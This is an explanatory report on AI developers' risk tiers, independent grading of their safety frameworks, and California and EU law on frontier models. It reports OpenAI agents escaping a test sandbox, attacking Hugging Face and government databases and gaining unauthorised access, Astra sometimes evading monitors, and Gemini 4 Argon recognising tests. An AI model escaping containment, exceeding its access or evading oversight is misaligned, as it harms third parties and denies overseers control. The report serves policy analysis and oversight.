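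The finding about research speed is harder to interpret. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, automation was plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seemed likely to produce still more acceleration. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains the doubling with an example. If developers normally triple their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, progress is ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. Doubling the rate of progress would mean making the 81-fold gain in a single year. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily be enough, because twice the effort may not bring twice the progress.

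In July Anthropic made the test stricter. The pace must now also be double the fastest pace that Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if AI tools were all that prevented a much sharper slowdown.

Anthropic had already struggled with such judgements in February, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the older, lower threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It admitted that ruling out this capability was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

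In the August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the unredacted text of that section and thought the public version understated the acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

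METR also analysed internal data that Anthropic provided from mid-August to late October, and interviewed the company's staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was responsible for much of the change. This is strong evidence of acceleration, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic met the threshold, because METR compared the pace with the previous year's, while Anthropic's test compares it with the pace expected without AI's help and with the fastest earlier run of progress.

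On November 9, in the system card for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, it said it had determined that the threshold was met. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The system card was about one model, while the prospectus was about the company's rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes.

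Counting expectations makes sense because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, when safeguards may come too late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing forecasts for future models. Anthropic did not say in the prospectus which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. A company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks broadly, so the wording may be cautious.

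The practical effect of the determination is also uncertain. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP, but did not specify which part. Outside review becomes compulsory when a report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the research threshold. Anthropic has said that its pace of progress meets the threshold but Mythos 5.2 does not, so it could argue that it has no such model yet.

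CB-1 matters more to a deploying firm than the research threshold does, because the measures Anthropic plans for the research threshold concern its own laboratories, staff and testing and do not directly limit what customers may do. Zinner found no announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom two days later, so a firm that watched only the newsroom could have missed it.

### One model, two releases

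Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Any dangerous ability the model has is present in both, but the safeguards determine how much of it a user can reach. Anthropic can therefore give Mythos to vetted organisations and offer Fable, which has tighter safeguards, more widely.

A customer therefore needs to know which form of a model it is buying, as well as which model. A bank might read about an impressive result for Mythos and find that Fable refuses the same task. Permission to use Fable also does not include permission to use Mythos. A supplier contract or internal approval that names only the underlying model omits the form, which determines who may use the product and for what.

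### The lost promise to pause

The most persistent criticism of version 3 is that Anthropic abandoned its promise not to build or release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The remaining part of the promise is in an appendix about competitors, which covers three situations.

If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon follow, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It can end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all rivals with such models can make a strong safety case, it will match their protection or delay until it can. If one rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

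Anthropic has not committed to delay in a close race against a careless rival, when a pause would hurt it most. It says that it remains free to pause at any time and would "strongly consider" doing so. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company attributed the revision to the speed of AI development and the lack of federal agreement on regulation.

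The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on and had made it harder for developers and governments to trust one another. He gave the company credit for announcing the change in advance. He also reported that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change from inside Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake to begin with. In a follow-up, thezvi called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can revise it whenever it likes.

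The dispute continued that autumn. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3 among the reasons to doubt the company's commitment to safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by citing decisions that had involved some sacrifice, including the company's strict biological filters and a delay to Mythos.

By Anthropic's own account, the situation it feared had not arisen when it gave up the unconditional promise. Its argument about careless rivals is reasonable, and a lone pause might achieve little, but it could have kept the promise until a rival's conduct made a change necessary, or written a narrow exception like METR's escape clause. Amodei's examples show that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but a customer or regulator can't use them to predict when it will do so next.

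## Other developers' tiers and what independent reviewers found

Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon also write their own danger thresholds. All three call their top tier "critical", but they define the word differently. xAI, which makes the Grok models, dropped its capability thresholds in 2025. Researchers graded twelve developers' frameworks and gave most of them low marks.

### Google DeepMind's early-warning tests

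Google's main tier is the Critical Capability Level, the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets such levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. To set a level, Google traces the main ways a model could lead to the harm and identifies the minimum abilities it would need. The current version, 3.1, published on 17 April, added the Tracked Capability Level, a lower tier for significant but not severe harm. One tracked level covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their surroundings that Google can't rule out that they could significantly undermine human control.

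Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations. It tries to give the model the supporting software and computing time that people are likely to add later, then tests it on specific threat scenarios. Google also sets an alert threshold for each critical level, which should give enough warning that a model won't reach that level unnoticed between full assessments.

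When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google judges how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan, which usually involves more safeguards. If the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google may change the alert threshold instead. That is sensible if the original threshold was too cautious, but a customer who hears of an alert can't tell which response will follow. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, and Google kept its safeguards active.

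Google doesn't automatically repeat the full assessment for later versions of a model. It does so if a version is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. A firm that has approved one version of Gemini therefore can't assume that Google fully reassessed the next.

Google can still sell a model that reaches a critical level for misuse, but it must first write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an "appropriate governance function" must agree. Google can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, and whether rivals already offer similar abilities with weaker protection. It may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

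Google doesn't say who makes up the governance function. Version 2.0 of the framework named three internal councils, but Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 had replaced them with that general term. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels and a stronger security standard but called the new governance section thin. In that section's single paragraph, Google says it has clearly allocated responsibilities but doesn't say who holds them.

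### Why Google held back Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, and released it only to vetted cybersecurity experts. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the restriction is meant to stop hackers from misusing the model. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such abilities safely required "a phased approach".

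The experts belonged to Google's Fairwind Programme. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reported that paid API users and subscribers to Google's most expensive consumer plan would get access next. Google wanted first to strengthen its defences against misuse and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. It also planned better monitoring for misalignment and stronger sandboxes. Google took part in the US government's voluntary process for early access to new models as well. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* quoted Kavukcuoglu as saying that trusted defenders would get Argon without its cyber guardrails.

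None of these accounts gives a Critical Capability Level as the reason for the restriction, though Google did assess Argon against its levels. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, which Google published in October 2026, separately assesses weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although Argon was automating some parts of the work. The commentator thezvi noted in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's summary of the assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds".

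The thresholds may well have influenced the restricted release, but Google publicly attributed it to the danger from hackers. OpenAI had been more explicit in August, when it tied its new controls on Astra to a named level that it couldn't rule out. A bank waiting for Argon could not have learned from the definitions in Google's framework when it would get access.

### Meta, xAI, Amazon and G42

Stelling and colleagues graded the developers' frameworks before February 2026, and the descriptions below are of the versions they read.

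Meta begins with a list of catastrophes and writes a scenario for how each might happen. A model crosses Meta's threshold if it "would uniquely enable" one of the scenarios. Meta then limits access to a small number of experts and commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail. Because of the word "uniquely", a model that could enable a scenario might not cross the threshold if people could already carry out that scenario with a rival's model.

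xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. The final version, in August, did not. It still describes the disasters xAI wants to prevent, such as attacks that kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but it says only that xAI "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risk is "material and unjustifiable". Grok 4, released in July 2025, had exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to share its test results. It did publish xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that September, which covers tests of the model's potential for abuse, its worrying tendencies and its dual-use abilities.

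Amazon's top tier is the Critical Capability Threshold. If a model exceeds it, the testers report to the senior vice-president responsible for developing the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. The Emirati company G42 is more specific about who is in charge. Its governance board has four named posts, including the general counsel, and the company promises yearly outside audits. G42 has four capability levels but describes its safeguards against misuse in detail only for the lower three.

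| Developer | Top tier | What triggers it | Effect on release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level | Abilities that could cause severe harm if Google added no safeguards | No general release until Google accepts the remaining risk | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Meta | Critical | The model would uniquely enable one of Meta's catastrophe scenarios | Only a few experts have access; development stops if safeguards fail | A leadership team |
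| xAI | None since August 2025 | No capability threshold | xAI "may" shut a system down temporarily | Unclear |
| Amazon | Critical Capability Threshold | Test results above the threshold | Amazon aims not to expose the dangerous ability | Senior leadership receives the testers' report |

Amazon's tiers concern the models it develops. A hospital that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud still has to look to Anthropic for Claude's rating.

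### What "critical" means for cyberattacks

Google considers a model critical in cybersecurity if it gives attackers "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". The baseline is a world without generative AI, so the threshold depends on how much more damage people could do with the model's help, whether or not the targets are well defended.

OpenAI's Critical level depends on what the model can do to hardened targets. In Meta's first cyber scenario, the model must automate a whole attack on a large company's network, either very quickly or much more cheaply than hackers for hire. The network must be fully patched and require more than a password to log in. Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

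Suppose a model can't defeat strong defences but helps thousands of amateur criminals break into clinics with outdated software. The total damage could be severe enough for Google to call the model critical. The same ability would not meet OpenAI's definition of Critical or fit Meta's scenario, because the clinics are easy targets. A firm that compared only the labels might conclude that Google's model was the most dangerous, even if all three developers' models had the same abilities.

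OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it develops a Critical model, whereas Google requires safeguards against misuse only before outside release. In that respect, Google's critical level works more like OpenAI's High. Google also recommends a lower standard of protection against theft for a model that is critical in cybersecurity than for one that can automate AI research. It expects automated defences to limit the damage if someone steals the model, and judges that stricter security would hold back innovation too much.

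Google's wording used to be more precise. Version 2.0 had two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks, and version 3.0 merged them into one general definition. Google doesn't give a number for "sufficient" or "severe", so even an expert with all of its test results might struggle to say whether a model had reached the threshold.

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, published in February 2026 by the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, described an "emerging industry consensus" on the core thresholds, based on discussions among its member companies. It also explained that cyber thresholds are hard to set because a developer has to weigh the benefit to defenders, who use many of the same skills as attackers. Argon's early testers, for instance, found a flaw in hospital software that exposed personal information. Whatever consensus exists hasn't produced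 common wording, since the definition Google published two months after the paper still differs from OpenAI's.

### A median score of 18%

Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks in a study at the research organisation SaferAI. The frameworks came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Amazon, G42, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic and Naver. Mistral and Zhipu were among the companies that had promised a framework but not published one, while DeepSeek and Alibaba had never promised one.

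The researchers adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They divided these into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company finds risks, how it analyses them and decides what is acceptable, what it does to reduce them, and who is responsible. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100% using its own checklist. A bare mention scored 10% and a moderately developed commitment 50%, and "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored the fourth, then two more checked the scores for consistency. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores.

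Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, the median, while xAI scored 16% and Cohere came last with 8%. The standard was deliberately demanding, and AI developers have had only a few years to build what airlines built over decades. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable.

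The biggest shortfall was in governance, where a company that copied all the best practices would have scored 75% but the median company scored 20%. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer's role in any detail, and seven companies said nothing about internal audits of how they manage AI risk. Other industries have long used both. In risk analysis, a company that copied all the best practices would have scored only 39%, perhaps because nobody has worked out good methods yet.

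Several gaps affect what a customer can learn from a tier. No company stated what probability of severe harm it would consider unacceptable. None set a firm numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for new kinds of risk. The median score for safeguards against a model that escapes human control was 6%, because developers mostly described research they hoped to do.

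### How far to trust the grades

The researchers graded documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents suggest. xAI's missing model card is an example of worse behavior. They also gave credit for having a rule without judging whether it was a good one, so a company could earn a high mark for a clearly written threshold that was much too high to catch a dangerous model. G42 came third, but SaferAI had helped write its framework.

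AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also ranks Google higher, but Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. They attribute the difference to method. The other two assessments also consider a company's published research and model cards, while Meta gains in their scoring because its framework has more explicit commitments and fewer phrases like "if deemed necessary". A firm choosing a supplier should probably give more weight to the broader assessments, because a developer's practices affect the product more than how firmly it words its policy.

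The grades are also out of date. They cover Anthropic's version 2.2 and Google's version 3.0, and both companies have since published new versions. Anthropic's lead rested partly on commitments that it gave up in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues noted that Anthropic at least explained the change at length. xAI and Google gave no clear justification when they weakened their commitments in 2025. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped its promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google removed a figure from its definition of dangerously fast AI research and added a provision that lets it consider rivals' models when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

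Developers give reasons for keeping their options open, mostly in their own documents rather than in reply to the graders. Google argues that the science of assessing AI risk is young and some subjective judgement is unavoidable, so it may choose safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold. It adds that some of its safeguards will do society little good unless all developers adopt them. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage against careless rivals. Cohere leaves out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers the research on those dangers immature.

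These are fair reasons to revise a threshold or not put a number on it, but they don't explain why Google can't name the people who approve a release, since naming them requires no new science.

A long safety report doesn't necessarily help outsiders. Google's report on Argon runs to 217 pages, and thezvi welcomed the length but complained that he often couldn't tell what a score meant. He also accused Google of comparing Argon with whichever earlier Gemini model made it look better on a given test. One important result was unfavourable to Google, because Argon recognised tests much more often than its predecessors did, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use.

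### What a buyer can infer, and what evaluators could add

A high tier is fairly good evidence that a model has a dangerous ability or is close to having one, because companies don't usually call their own products dangerous without reason. Cybersecurity is a partial exception, since companies can also use a model's hacking skill to sell it to defenders.

A low tier, or none, is much weaker evidence of safety. xAI has no capability thresholds, so its models have no capability tier, and Anthropic can't report that a model crossed a cyber threshold because it never set one. An insurer comparing Gemini, Grok and Claude therefore can't rank them by tier. It would learn more by asking each supplier how the safeguards performed on the version the insurer plans to use, and whether anyone outside the company checked.

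Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to certify a system's tier after examining the evidence. They argue that developers work quickly but without independent verification, while regulators have authority but are slow and use crude measures. The tier would also depend on the field in which customers use the system, so the same abilities could put it in a higher tier in defence or finance. No developer's capability tiers currently take the field of use into account.

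OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are more modest. According to ITPro, the evaluators can use unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can question the staff responsible. Apollo will investigate whether selected models, some unreleased, could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether the existing safeguards would detect this. METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

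OpenAI acknowledged that the work also supports its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety that it and five other companies signed in September. The announcement came the same week California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and dozens of other incidents. Evaluators brought in under political pressure can still do good work, but their reports will be more useful to customers if OpenAI can't withhold unwelcome findings.

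Evaluators may help deploying firms most by providing evidence about monitoring. A bank that lets Astra make payments relies partly on OpenAI's monitors to stop unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's tests showed that Astra can sometimes evade them. If METR or Apollo measured how often Astra evades the monitors, the bank could decide which payments still need a person's approval.

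## California and EU law on developers' risk frameworks

Until recently, a developer that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than bad publicity. That changed in California on 1 January 2026, when the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. It was the first US state law specifically on the safety of frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The European Union has its own rules for the most capable models, and its Code of Practice calls for developers to define risk tiers. In both places, the duties attached to the tiers fall on developers and affect most other firms only indirectly.

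### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model above its compute threshold. It places stricter duties on the developers with the highest revenue, which it calls large developers. A hospital that only buys access to such a model has no duties under the law, however heavily it relies on the model.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Kodama and Chen list the dangers that the framework has to cover:

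- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks that a model carries out on its own
- conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- models that escape the control of their developers or users

The framework must also define the developer's capability thresholds, which may have several tiers, and describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft.

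California law leaves each developer to set its own risk thresholds, then makes them binding, with fines for violations. A developer can change its framework, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fines, so a watchdog group that finds a breach has to persuade the state to act.

A developer that must obey its own document has a reason to write it vaguely, since a court might hesitate to fine a company for choosing the more convenient of two plausible readings. The first public accusation under the law, in February 2026, involved unclear wording. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this rating should have triggered OpenAI's safeguards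 against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, which it believed the model lacked. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI admitted that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous".

With each new model, a developer must also publish a transparency report. In it, a large developer must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, give their results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The state can fine a large developer for false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Every three months, large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. Employees who assess or manage these risks can report a serious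 danger to the Attorney General, and the law protects them from retaliation. That protection could be as useful as the reports, because few outsiders see a developer's tests.

### Which incidents a developer has to report

A developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

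The July break-in at Hugging Face probably fell outside this duty. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running.

The second reason might not hold if the agents deceived OpenAI while escaping. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law exempts tests designed to bring out that deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. If the reporting rule did apply, OpenAI would have had to inform the state, but not the public.

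New York's RAISE Act, a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require more detailed frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. In July, Lehane (2026) wrote in OpenAI's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that Illinois was the latest state to advance frontier safety legislation. In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, saying that it wanted to raise the standard of safety and security across the industry (Fortune, 2026).

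### The missing tiers for GPT-5.6 and Astra

OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. It used one, the Preparedness Framework, to rate Astra Critical. It wrote the other, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations and published it in May 2026. OpenAI has named this second document as its framework under SB 53. The document also serves as the public summary of the safety framework that OpenAI needs under the EU's Code of Practice.

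OpenAI's governance framework covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI defines tiers from 1 to 3 for each of these risks except harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. It considers its methods for assessing manipulation risk immature and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

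In cybersecurity, Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the definitions of High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework, and the biological tiers do the same. The loss-of-control tiers are new:

| Tier | What the model can do | How well it can evade control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with several steps, but falls short of expert humans | Deceives only in narrow situations, when heavily prompted |
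| 2 | Matches an expert on long, complex tasks, though with different strengths and weaknesses | Reliably evades many kinds of test, including monitors that read its reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Hides well enough that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control |

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by failing to publish these tiers. The complaint covers the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article that relays Fortune's reporting. Midas found no tier in any of the three system cards, and no sections matching the four risks. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that companies may choose their own rules but must then follow them.

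OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that it publishes its results in its system cards and safety frameworks, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach. By this account, the governance framework explains how OpenAI's existing practices meet its legal duties. OpenAI had described how the two documents relate in much the same way when it published the governance framework.

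OpenAI promised to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but it did not expressly promise to publish tier numbers. The details could be test results and a discussion of safeguards. Midas has a better argument from SB 53 itself, which requires developers to summarize the results of assessments made under their frameworks. If a developer assesses a model by comparing it with three tiers, the model's tier is the most obvious result.

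The omission makes little difference in cybersecurity, where anyone can match Astra's Critical rating to Tier 3. But the Preparedness Framework has no separate category for loss of control, so readers can't work out Astra's loss-of-control tier from its other ratings. A model meets Tier 2 only if it can reliably evade detection. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors in tests, but readers of the system card can't tell whether OpenAI thought this was close enough to reliable evasion.

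Midas also objected that without the tier, nobody can check whether Astra has the safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires. Knowing the tier wouldn't be enough, because the public framework doesn't list the safeguards for each tier. OpenAI commits only to matching its safeguards to a model's abilities and planned release, and to holding the model back if too much risk remains. A customer who learned that Astra was in Tier 2 for loss of control would still have to ask OpenAI which safeguards it had applied.

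### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

The state argues that OpenAI could have foreseen the Hugging Face attack because it was using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The complaint alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

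The complaint also alleges that agents attacked foreign government databases holding sensitive health information and gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to provide details of all the incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

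The state brings two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one under its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim is under SB 53. That statute might still become relevant, because a plaintiff can use the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices, to challenge a breach of another statute. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, an allegation similar to the one Midas makes under SB 53.

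The older laws probably suit the state's aims better. California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, while SB 53's penalties are fines. A nuisance claim also doesn't depend on what OpenAI wrote in its framework, so the company can't defeat it by pointing to an ambiguous sentence. Civil penalties under the older laws would be much smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant compared with up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, though the total would depend on how many violations the state could prove.

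OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He cited the technical and independent reports on the incident and the company's stronger safeguards. No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was reported.

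The state says that OpenAI misled customers and others about its testing, but it has not accused the customers of anything. A business that relied on OpenAI's assurances about testing when it approved the company as a supplier may therefore need to review them, even before a court decides whether they were false.

### The EU's class of models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act has rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with systemic risk. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or effects are comparable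 to those of models with systemic risk, considering factors such as how many businesses use it.

A model can therefore enter the EU class without reaching any of its developer's own capability thresholds. Good safeguards added by the developer also don't remove it from the class.

Article 53 of the Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source ones. A provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build the model into their own systems, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce those risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against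 attack.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how a provider can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must demonstrate compliance in other ways. Kodama and Chen note that companies outside the Code may get more requests for information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

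Signatories must assess the same four risks that appear in OpenAI's governance framework. For each risk, they define tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model has already reached. Signatories must also explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They set the boundaries between tiers, but the AI Office can question their reasons.

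The Code allows signatories to use something other than tiers for additional risks they identify, but not for these four. OpenAI's decision not to define tiers for harmful manipulation is therefore hard to reconcile with the Code, unless the fuller framework OpenAI gives the AI Office includes them. This looks like a more serious gap than the missing tier numbers for Astra, because OpenAI can't place a model in a tier it hasn't defined.

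A signatory should also hire independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model counts as similarly safe to or safer than an earlier one. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release. The signatory's security must at least protect the model from insiders and from outside attackers without state backing. The Code counts a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider.

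| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Developers or models covered | Developers that use at least 10²⁶ operations to train a model; stricter duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission adds |
| Who defines the tiers | The developer | The developer, under the Code's conditions |
| Shortest deadline for reporting an incident | 24 hours, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
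| Other deadlines | 15 days | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models placed on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, and require providers to restrict or withdraw them. A withdrawal would affect every European business that used the model, whatever risk tier the developer had assigned it.

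### What reaches other firms in the EU

The AI Act calls a firm that builds a model into an AI system a downstream provider, and a firm that uses an AI system in its work a deployer. A business can be both. A downstream provider is entitled to documentation from the model's developer that helps it understand the model's abilities and limits and meet its own legal duties. The documentation must cover, among other things, the model's intended tasks, the rules on acceptable use, the formats it accepts and produces, and some information about its training data. It need not state the developer's risk tier for the model. A firm that only uses a finished product has no right to this documentation.

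The Code also requires signatories to tell both kinds of firm how to report serious incidents, so a company whose AI agent does something dangerous should know whom to contact at the developer.

A firm that modifies a model substantially becomes the provider of the modified model. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Customers rarely know that figure, so for a model with systemic risk they can use a third of 10²⁵ operations as the threshold instead. A firm that exceeds the threshold with such a model takes on the duties of a systemic-risk provider.

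Separate rules apply to high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, regardless of the underlying model's size. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, and make it accurate and secure enough for its purpose. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law.

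Two hypothetical staffing agencies in Ghent use the same frontier model. The first uses it unmodified to summarise client contracts. The second fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens from old job applications and uses it to rank new applicants.

Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter, or adjustable number, in the model. If the model has 100 billion parameters, the second agency's fine-tuning takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The threshold for becoming the provider of a new general-purpose model is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly 100,000 times what the agency uses, so the agency does not become one, and very few businesses would come close to the threshold.

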